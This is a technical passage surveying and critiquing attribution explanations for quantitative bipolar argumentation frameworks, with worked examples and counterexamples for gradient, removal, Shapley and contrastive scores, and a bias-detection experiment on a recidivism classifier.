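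Yin and colleagues derive completeness from the proposition that B's score stays constant when B's base score changes. They infer this proposition from the formula for the score, in which τ(B) does not appear. The inference is wrong because k depends on which side is ahead, and that can depend on τ(B). The conference version of *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* makes the same claim and refers to the technical report for the proof.

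The examples in the report could not have revealed the problem. In the Twitter thread, setting C's base score to 0 makes attack stronger than support, but A's base score is 0.5, so k is 0.5 whichever is stronger. If A's base score were 0.2, its strength would be 0.35 and C's score would be 0.6. Setting C's base score to 0 would then lower A's strength by 0.19, not the predicted 0.30. In the film example, support remains stronger than attack whichever single base score is set to 0.

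One more condition would correct the guarantee. Completeness holds on a single path if the stronger of attack and support stays the same at every argument along it, or if every argument where the stronger one changes has a base score of 0.5. Frameworks in which every base score is 0.5 therefore meet this condition.

### Ties and zero scores

The switch also creates points where the score does not exist. If the supporter in the example has strength 0.3, it ties with the attacker. Raising the supporter's strength slightly increases the topic's strength at a rate of 0.8, while lowering it reduces the topic's strength at a rate of 0.2, so there is no single derivative. Yin and colleagues state that the score is always well defined, on the grounds that DF-QuAD consists of differentiable functions, but at a tie their formula gives only the rate for an increase. Čyras and colleagues had proposed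 the derivative only on the assumption that it exists.

Ties need not be rare, since one attacker and one supporter that both keep a default base score of 0.5 are enough to produce one. The two rates are equal if the argument they affect also has a base score of 0.5, but otherwise it would be better to report both.

The sign of a score is more reliable than its size. On a single path, a switch changes the slope from a multiple of τ to a multiple of 1 − τ, and neither is negative. Setting B's base score to 0 therefore cannot raise the topic's strength if B's score is positive, and cannot lower it if B's score is negative. Yin and colleagues call this property counterfactuality.

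Their statement of it also covers scores of zero, but it fails there. Suppose the topic has a base score of 0, an attacker at 0.6 and a supporter at 0.5. The attack is stronger than the support, so the topic's strength is 0. The attacker's score is also 0, because k is 0. But setting the attacker's base score to 0 raises the topic's strength to 0.5. As on the flat part of the ramp, a zero score only means that a small change would have no effect.

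### When several paths connect two arguments

If B reaches the topic along several paths, the chain rule adds up their contributions. The sum is still the correct derivative, but Yin and colleagues show with counterexamples that the guarantees for a single path no longer hold.

In one example, all base scores are 0.5. D supports B and C, and both support A, whose strength is 0.969. Each path from D to A contributes 0.0625 to D's attribution score, which is therefore 0.125. If completeness held, setting D's base score to 0 would lower A's strength by 0.0625. The actual fall is 0.094, because B and C partly duplicate each other, so weakening both at once lowers A's strength by more than the sum of their separate slopes would imply.

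Even the sign can mislead. In another counterexample, an argument E with base score 0.6 has a score of −0.18, but setting its base score to 0 lowers the topic's strength from 0.316 to 0.1. One graph that produces these numbers has E supporting two supporters and one attacker of the topic. If these three have base scores of 0 and the topic has 0.1, the topic's strength is

0.1 + 0.9e(1 − e),

where e is E's base score. This curve rises until e = 0.5 and then falls. At 0.6, a little less of E would help the topic, but with no E at all the topic would lose everything it had gained. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, describe the same kind of conflict.

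Yin and colleagues call these failures "a feature, not a bug", because a faithful score has to reflect whatever the rule does. That is a fair defence of the gradient as an account of small changes. It also means a user should check the number of paths before using a score to predict the effect of removing the argument.

### Computing the scores in a large graph

Backpropagation gives all the scores for one topic in a single backward pass through the graph. Yin and colleagues state that the time this takes grows linearly with the number of arguments. More precisely, it grows linearly with the number of arguments plus the number of attacks and supports. In a dense graph, attacks and supports can far outnumber arguments.

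In one example, gradient scores explain the conclusion of a fraud-detection framework with 48 arguments, each with a base score of 0.5. The topic argument is that a case is fraud and an investigation should start. Its strength is 0.254, too low to justify an investigation. Of the other 47 arguments, 29 have positive gradient scores and 18 have negative ones.

Many of these scores are tiny. The argument that the case meets the legal elements of fraud has a strength above 0.99999998 and a score of about 0.000000015. Individual pieces of evidence, such as a payment account with a high-risk record, have even lower scores. The scores are tiny because so much evidence supports the same conclusion that no single piece makes much difference, as in the "1 OR 1" example. The gradient is correct here, but an investigator who reads the tiny scores as a sign of weak evidence would be wrong.

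### Contesting a conclusion by changing the edges

A user may accept every argument in a framework and still disagree with how much each one counts. Someone who cares little about acting, for example, may think a film's rating depends on it too much. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) represents such preferences by giving each attack or support a weight between 0 and 1. The weight multiplies the strength of the attacking or supporting argument before the rule combines it with the others.

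They then differentiate the topic's strength with respect to the weights instead of the base scores. This gives each edge a score, whose sign follows the same rules as for base scores. Strengthening a direct support can't lower the topic's strength, and each attack further along a single path reverses the direction of the effect. Again, they give no guarantees when several paths lead from an edge to the topic.

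These scores are meant to solve the "contestability problem", which is to find weights that give the topic a desired strength.

1. Calculate the topic's strength, and stop if it is within 0.01 of the desired value.
2. Raise the weight of one edge by 0.00001, recalculate the strength, and divide the change by 0.00001. Restore the weight and repeat this for every edge.
3. Move each weight in proportion to its score, in the direction that brings the topic closer to the desired strength. Set any weight that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit.
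4. Return to step 1, for at most 1,000 rounds. If that fails, start again from different weights.

Suppose that the topic with strength 0.36 has weights of 1 on both edges, and a user thinks its strength should be 0.28. The edge scores are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the support and −0.8 × 0.3 = −0.24 for the attack. Subtracting 0.5 times each score from its edge's weight lowers the support's weight to 0.8. The attack's weight would rise to 1.12, but it is capped at 1. The supporter's weighted strength falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the topic's strength becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.28, as the user wanted.

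Not every requested strength is attainable. The topic's strength is highest when all supports in the graph have weight 1 and all attacks have weight 0. It is lowest when the attacks on the topic have weight 1, the supports for it have weight 0, and the remaining weights are set to make the attackers as strong as possible. Yin and colleagues prove that every value between these limits is attainable. In the small example, the limits are 0.14 and 0.60.

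Their own illustration falls outside the limits. In this version of the film framework, the film has a strength of 0.827 and a user would prefer 0.3. The rule adds the supporters' weighted strengths to the log-odds of the base score, subtracts the attackers' weighted strengths, and converts the result back to a strength. Acting has a strength of 0.168, themes 0.125 and writing, the only attacker, 0.020. Ignoring both supporters and giving writing full weight would lower the log-odds by at most 0.313, from 1.56 to 1.25, or a strength of 0.78. To reach 0.3, the user would have to challenge the film's base score or add new arguments.

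The edge scores for this example would have been a warning. The largest is 0.024, for the support from acting, and setting that edge's weight to 0 lowers the film's strength only to 0.802.

### How well the algorithm worked

Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 randomly generated frameworks for each setting. One set resembled recommender systems, with 10 to 100 arguments and about as many edges, and they evaluated it under DF-QuAD and two other rules. The other set resembled small neural networks, with up to 65 arguments and 904 edges.

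| | Recommender-like | Network-like |
|---|---|---|
| Desired strength reached | 100% | 100% |
| Most attempts needed | 4 | 2 |
| Longest average time for any setting | under 1.5 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Longest median time for any setting | under 0.12 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

The perfect success rate is limited evidence because the desired strength was always the midpoint of the attainable range, and the tests included no requests near the limits. In the recommender-like set, about 13% of topic arguments also have no attackers or supporters because of how the edges were generated. Their attainable range is a single point, so they already have the desired strength.

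A much simpler method would also always succeed. One could move all the weights gradually from the setting that gives the topic its lowest strength to the one that gives its highest, and stop at the desired strength. The gradient method should change mainly the weights of influential edges and leave the rest of the user's preferences mostly alone. Yin and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved, so their experiments do not show whether it does.

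Backpropagation could shorten the running times. It would need one backward pass per round, while step 2 recalculates the strengths once for each edge, or 904 times per round in the largest graph. Yin and colleagues chose the slower method because it is simpler to program and also works on graphs with cycles.

They suggest that the algorithm could help debug neural networks, since one can write a network as a weighted QBAF with neurons as arguments. Changing the network's weights to correct one output is much like training it on one example, and could worsen the outputs for other inputs. For future work, they propose looking for weights that satisfy several requests at once.

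New weights can also produce the desired strength without being reasonable. For example, a user could get a favourable rating by giving weight 0 to a valid objection. Yin and colleagues left user studies and tests on real frameworks for later, so whether people understand the edge scores, trust them and can act on them remains an open question.

### Truth discovery

Truth discovery is the problem of deciding which sources to trust and which claims to believe when sources contradict each other. In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020), Joseph Singleton proposed treating both sources and claims as arguments. A source and its claim support each other, because a trustworthy source makes a claim more believable and a believable claim makes its source more trustworthy. Contradictory claims attack each other.

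*Applying Attribution Explanations in Truth-Discovery Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2024) examines an example with 11 sources and 6 claims about the year, place and theme of an exhibition. Sources start at 0.5 and claims at 0, so a claim needs evidence to be believed. The paper uses removal and Shapley scores, not gradients, to explain the strength of the claim that the theme was art. The four sources that made the claim mattered most. One of them mattered more than the other three because it had also given a year that another source confirmed.

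The mutual supports create cycles, so we can't calculate the strengths in a single pass. Yin and colleagues used a rule called quadratic energy and repeated the calculation until the strengths settled. When the strengths settle, we can still calculate a gradient, but it has to include the feedback. For example, if one source and one claim support each other, the strengths settle at 0.522 and 0.214. The source's score for the claim is 0.71, but it would be 0.62 if we ignored the claim's support for the source. In some cyclic graphs, the strengths oscillate forever, so there is no final strength to differentiate.

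## When do gradient, removal and Shapley scores for arguments disagree?

Gradient, removal and Shapley scores can rank the arguments in a framework differently, and can differ on whether an argument helps or harms the conclusion. Kampik and colleagues compared four scoring functions under five rules for calculating strengths, and worked out which of several desirable principles each combination satisfies. They considered only acyclic graphs.

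The functions can give different scores even with only three arguments. Suppose that c supports b, b attacks the topic argument a, and all base scores are 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, b has strength 0.75 and a has strength 0.125. The four functions score b's effect on a as follows.

- The removal score is a's strength minus the strength it would have without b, which is 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375.
- The intrinsic removal score deletes c's support for b before making the same comparison, so that b gets no credit for strength it owes to c. With b at 0.5, a would have strength 0.25, and the score is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.
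- The Shapley score averages over the two orders in which b and c can join. Adding b first lowers a by 0.25, and adding it after c lowers a by 0.375, so the average is −0.3125.
- The gradient is −0.25. If b's base score rises by 0.01, its strength rises by only 0.005, because c already supplies half of the distance to 1. The strength of a then falls by half of that.

| Function | Score of b | Score of c | Sum |
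|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Intrinsic removal | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Shapley | −0.3125 | −0.0625 | −0.375 |
| Gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Arguments b and c matter equally by the gradient. Argument b matters three times as much as c by removal, because removing b also cuts c off from a, and five times as much by the Shapley scores.

### What each function guarantees

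All five rules combine the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number and use it to adjust the base score. Quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule add up the supporters' strengths and subtract the attackers'. DF-QuAD and a variant, squared DF-QuAD, use the products described earlier. The Euler-based top rule counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter.

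The table shows under how many of the five rules each function always satisfies each principle.

| Principle | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the topic's strength differs from its base score, some argument has a non-zero score | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| The scores add up to the topic's strength minus its base score | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| An argument with no path to the topic scores zero | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
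| Local faithfulness: a non-zero score has the same sign as the effect of a small increase in the base score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement with removal: the score has the same sign as the removal score, or both are zero | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two rules in the first row are quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule.

Kampik and colleagues prove the gradient's guarantee on the condition that the rule is differentiable, and they count DF-QuAD as differentiable. But as the previous section showed, DF-QuAD has no derivative at some ties between attack and support. The Euler-based top rule has a similar problem when two attackers tie for strongest.

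For each of the removal, Shapley and gradient scores, there is one principle that only that score satisfies under all five rules. This is to be expected, because those principles restate the scores' definitions. Agreement with removal describes the removal score, local faithfulness describes a derivative, and adding up to the total is one of the axioms from which Shapley values are derived. The table is therefore a guide to what each score means, but it can't show which is best.

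Intrinsic removal has no such principle of its own. Kampik and colleagues say they could have written one to fit it, but that this would be pointless. Intrinsic removal can also miss an argument's effect entirely. If b has a base score of 0 and gets all its strength from c, its intrinsic removal score is 0, although removing b would free a from b's attack.

### A case where no score can satisfy both principles

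Local faithfulness and agreement with removal can conflict. In Kampik and colleagues' example, argument e supports arguments b, c and d. Argument b supports the topic, while c and d attack it. The topic has a base score of 0.5, and b, c and d have base scores of 0, so they get all their strength from e.

If e has base score s, then b, c and d all have strength s. The combined attack on the topic is 1 − (1 − s)² = 2s − s² and the support is s. Attack is ahead by s − s², so the topic's strength is

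0.5 − 0.5s(1 − s).

This curve falls from 0.5 at s = 0 to 0.375 at s = 0.5, then rises back to 0.5 at s = 1. At first, e increases the combined effect of the two attackers more than the effect of the one supporter. But as the attackers grow stronger, their effects overlap more, and at full strength the two together have no more effect than one.

At s = 0.6 the topic's strength is 0.38. The gradient is s − 0.5 = +0.1, so slightly more confidence in e would raise the topic's strength. Removing e would raise it to 0.5, so the removal score is −0.12. A score must be negative to agree with removal, but local faithfulness rules out a negative score, so no function can satisfy both principles here. The Shapley score is −0.09, which agrees with removal in this case, though in other graphs it can have the opposite sign.

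The same curve rules out a stronger form of faithfulness, which would require the score's sign to hold for changes of any size. At s = 0.2 the gradient is −0.3 and the topic's strength is 0.42. Raising s to 0.5 lowers the strength to 0.375, but raising s to 0.9 increases it to 0.455.

Kampik and colleagues conjecture that the gradient does have this stronger property in frameworks where raising any base score can move any strength in only one direction. The conjecture fails when the gradient is zero. Under quadratic energy, if a topic's only supporter has a base score of 0, its gradient is also 0, but raising that base score to 1 increases the topic's strength from 0.5 to 0.75. The conjecture is true when the gradient is non-zero. If the gradient is positive at the current base score and the strength never falls as the base score rises, every larger base score must give a higher strength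 and every smaller one a lower strength.

### When several arguments do the same work

Suppose two arguments with strength 1 both attack a topic with a base score of 0.5. Under DF-QuAD the topic's strength is 0. Removing either attacker, or slightly changing its base score, leaves the topic's strength at 0, so the removal scores and gradients are all zero and don't account for the topic's loss of 0.5. The Shapley scores are −0.25 each, because they average over both orders of adding the attackers, and in each order the first attacker lowers the topic's strength by 0.5 and the second has no further effect. This is the "1 OR 1" example again, and the same kind of saturation that affects gradients in neural networks.

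Quadratic energy avoids exact zeros, but the scores can still become very small. Kampik and colleagues consider a topic with a base score of 0.5 and n supporters, each with a base score of 1. The topic's strength is 0.5 + 0.5n²/(1 + n²), which gives each supporter the following scores.

| Supporters | Total rise in strength | Shapley | Removal | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
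| 2 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.481 | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With one supporter, the gradient, removal and Shapley scores agree exactly. With ten, the gradients add up to only 2% of the rise in the topic's strength. Kampik and colleagues suggest that such tiny scores can mislead, since each supporter accounts for a tenth of the total. But a Shapley score of 0.05 would mislead someone deciding whether to withdraw one supporter, because removing it would lower the topic's strength by only 0.001.

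In the film example from the previous section, all four functions give writing a negative score and every other argument a positive one, and acting scores highest. They differ on the arguments in between. Directing and the first actor both have a removal score of 0.0078, but their Shapley scores are 0.0112 and 0.0041. The actor affects the film only through acting, so it contributes nothing in the orders where it comes before acting.

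An argument's distance from the topic does not reliably predict its score either. Suppose that c attacks b and b attacks the topic a, with base scores of 0.9 for c and 0.5 for the other two. Under DF-QuAD, c reduces b's strength to 0.05, so removing b would raise a by only 0.025. Removing c would return b to 0.5 and lower a by 0.225, a change nine times as large. Kampik and colleagues considered requiring that closer arguments score at least as high, but found counterexamples for every combination of function and rule except the gradient under the Euler-based top rule, which they left open.

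### Scoring groups of arguments

One person in a debate may put forward several arguments, and their combined effect can't always be inferred from their individual scores. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) extends the four functions to sets of arguments and shows that two arguments can each have a negative removal score while the pair has a positive one.

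We can show how by adapting a graph from the previous section, where the topic's strength was 0.1 + 0.9e(1 − e), which peaks when e is 0.5. Suppose e has a base score of 0, and d and f support it with base scores of 0.5 each. Together they raise e to 0.75, past the peak, and the topic's strength is 0.269. Removing either one lowers e to 0.5 and raises the topic to 0.325. Removing both lowers the topic to 0.1. The removal score is therefore −0.056 for each argument and +0.169 for the pair.

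Removing sets of arguments also solves the problem of the two full-strength attackers, because removing both restores the topic's strength to 0.5. When applied to sets, all the functions except the gradient satisfy the principle that at least one score must be non-zero if the topic's strength has changed.

Naudot and colleagues define the gradient score of a set as the largest gradient of any argument in it. This identifies the best single argument to strengthen, but it doesn't measure a joint effect. In the example with d and f, both gradients are −0.225, so the pair's score is also −0.225. Adding the gradients instead would estimate the effect of raising all the base scores slightly and equally. The general version that Naudot and colleagues define first allows this, because it can combine the gradients in any way.

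Taking the maximum satisfies two principles that the other functions violate. If two sets have scores of the same sign, their union has that sign too, and enlarging a set never lowers its score. These are doubtful advantages. The pair d and f helps the topic although each alone harms it, so a measure of joint effect should violate the first principle.

The Shapley version treats the chosen set as one player and every other argument as a separate player, so scores for different sets come from different games and need not add up to the total change. Suppose three supporters with base scores of 0.5 raise a topic from 0.5 to 0.9375 under DF-QuAD. Two of them scored as a pair get 0.281 and the third scored alone gets 0.146, which gives 0.427 instead of the full increase of 0.4375. The scores do add up if one fixes the groups in advance and uses them throughout, in which case the third supporter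 gets 0.156. Fixed groups also make the calculation faster because there are fewer players.

### Scoring the attacks and supports

An argument can raise a topic's strength along one path through the graph and lower it along another, and a single score for the argument doesn't show both effects. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *Explaining Arguments' Strength*, therefore give Shapley scores to the graph's edges, which are attacks and supports. An edge's score is the average change in the topic's strength when that edge is added, over all orders in which the edges could be added.

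In their worked example, β and γ support the topic α, δ attacks both β and γ, and ζ attacks δ. All base scores are 0.5, and α has strength 0.805 under DF-QuAD. The supports from β and γ have Shapley scores of 0.169 each, the two attacks by δ have −0.032 each, and the attack by ζ has 0.031. These add up to 0.305, the rise in α's strength from its base score. Deleting β's support would lower α's strength by only 0.117, less than its Shapley score of 0.169, because γ's support partly duplicates it.

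As with gradient scores, the sign is guaranteed to indicate the effect of deleting an edge only if a single path leads from that edge to the topic.

The fraud-detection framework from the previous section has 47 edges, so computing one edge's exact Shapley score would require over 70 trillion subsets of the other edges. *Explaining Arguments' Strength* instead estimates each score from 1,000 random subsets, and reports that the estimates usually settle after a few hundred. The largest scores are 0.255 for a support and −0.456 for an attack, both on edges that lead directly to the fraud conclusion. The smallest score has a magnitude of about 0.00003, still far larger than the smallest gradient scores in the same framework.

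A second case shows how edge scores can be misread. ChatGPT produced three arguments about the claim that children easily learn a foreign language well. One, that children lack the necessary cognitive maturity, attacks both the claim and an argument supporting it, about early immersion in the language. *Explaining Arguments’ Strength* adds up the edge scores along each path from this objection to the claim and gets −0.108 for the direct attack and +0.088 for the path through immersion. The second total is positive only because it includes the score for immersion's support of the claim, which outweighs the negative score for the objection's attack on immersion. The objection still harms the claim along that path, because it attacks an argument that supports the claim.

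### Why one conclusion rather than another

People who ask why a classifier chose "zebra" often want to know why it didn't choose a particular alternative. In September 2026, Yin and colleagues proposed scoring each argument by its effect on the gap in strength between two topic arguments. In their example, having stripes and being a herbivore both support "zebra". Being a herbivore supports "horse" and attacks "tiger", while having stripes supports "tiger" and attacks "horse". With all base scores at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives "zebra" a strength of 0.875 and the other two 0.5.

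Subtracting an argument's score for "horse" from its score for "zebra" gives its contrastive score.

| Function and argument | Zebra | Horse | Zebra rather than horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, stripes | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Gradient, herbivore | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Removal, stripes | 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.375 |
| Removal, herbivore | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Shapley, stripes | 0.1875 | −0.25 | 0.4375 |
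| Shapley, herbivore | 0.1875 | 0.25 | −0.0625 |

The individual scores for "zebra" don't distinguish stripes from being a herbivore, but the contrastive scores single out stripes. For "zebra" rather than "tiger", the two features swap scores. The negative scores for being a herbivore are more surprising, since zebras and horses both eat plants. They are negative because stripes already support "zebra", so another supporting feature can't raise it as much.

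Yin and colleagues prove that subtraction is the only way to compute the contrastive score if it depends only on the two individual scores and meets three conditions. It must change sign when the topics are swapped. It must equal the individual score for one topic when the score for the other is zero. It must also add up along a chain, so that the score for zebra over tiger equals the score for zebra over horse plus the score for horse over tiger.

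The proof adds an unconnected argument η to the graph. No argument affects η, so every score for it is zero. By the chain condition, the score for α over β is the score for α over η plus the score for η over β. By the other two conditions, the first term is the individual score for α and the second is the negative of the individual score for β, so the score for α over β is the individual score for α minus the one for β. For the gradient, this subtraction gives the derivative of the gap between α and β, much like the contrastive gradient that explains why a language model predicts "has" rather than "have".

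The chain condition also saves computation when there are many alternatives, because one can score only neighbouring pairs and add those scores to get the rest. Calculating each alternative's individual scores once and subtracting them would save just as much.

Contrastive scores inherit the disagreements between the functions they come from. In one of Yin and colleagues' counterexamples, removing an argument narrows the gap between two topics from 0.172 to 0.125, so its removal score is positive. Slightly increasing its base score would also narrow the gap, so its gradient is negative, at −0.156. Its Shapley score is 0.036. Shapley scores still account for the total, but only after a correction for the two topics' effect on each other.

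In a medical example of this correction, five symptoms bear on three diagnoses, which bear on three competing treatments. Antiviral therapy has the highest strength of the treatments at 0.356, followed by antibiotics at 0.237, a gap of 0.120. The Shapley scores of the symptoms, the diagnoses and the third treatment add up to 0.112, and the two leading treatments' effects on each other make up the rest.

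A positive PCR test favours the antiviral over the antibiotic more than any other symptom does. Asthma counts against both treatments about equally, so its contrastive score is close to zero. A raised white blood cell count barely affects the antiviral but counts heavily in the comparison because it supports the antibiotic. Yin and colleagues note that the example is simplified and not clinically validated.

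They also tested whether contrastive gradients can expose a bias planted in a classifier. They took records of 5,278 African-American and Caucasian defendants, each rated at low, medium or high risk of reoffending. For African-Americans only, they changed about 70% of the low ratings to medium and about 70% of the medium ratings to high. They then trained a small neural network on the altered data and rewrote the network as an argumentation framework.

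For one African-American defendant rated medium, changing only the race made the rating low. Yet race had the smallest of the eight gradient scores for "medium", −0.018. Its score for "medium" rather than "low" was 0.276, the largest of the eight. The score for "medium" alone was probably small because the planted bias moved some people from low to medium and others from medium to high, so the two effects on "medium" nearly cancelled.

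The pattern held on average over the 141 test cases that the network correctly rated medium but would have rated low if race were changed. Among the eight features, race had an average rank of 5.16 in the individual explanations and 2.62 in the contrastive ones. However, Yin and colleagues selected these cases because changing race switched the rating from medium to low, and the contrastive explanations compare those same two ratings. They did not report how often race ranks high when changing it makes no difference, so the test doesn't show the false alarm rate. Changing race and rerunning the network had already revealed the bias in each case, and the contrastive score adds a comparison with the other features.

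A different question is why new information reverses the order of two conclusions. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2024) explains such a reversal by finding the smallest sets of changed arguments that would have caused it without the other changes.

### Choosing a score

The choice depends on what the user might do with the answer. The gradient suits a user who may become slightly more or less confident in a witness, and it also shows how robust a conclusion is to small errors in the base scores. If the witness may withdraw the statement, the removal score gives the exact effect. Shapley scores, with each person's arguments grouped together, are the natural choice for dividing responsibility for a result among the people who argued for it. Yin et al. and Naudot et al. give much the same advice. To explain why one option beat another, the user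 can choose whichever of the three scoring methods fits and subtract the scores for one option from those for the other.

A user can calculate both the gradient and the removal score, since neither takes much compute. If they have opposite signs, as they did for e, the user can plot the topic's strength against that argument's base score. The plot for e would show that the topic is weakest when e's base score is in the middle of its range, which can't be worked out from the two scores alone.
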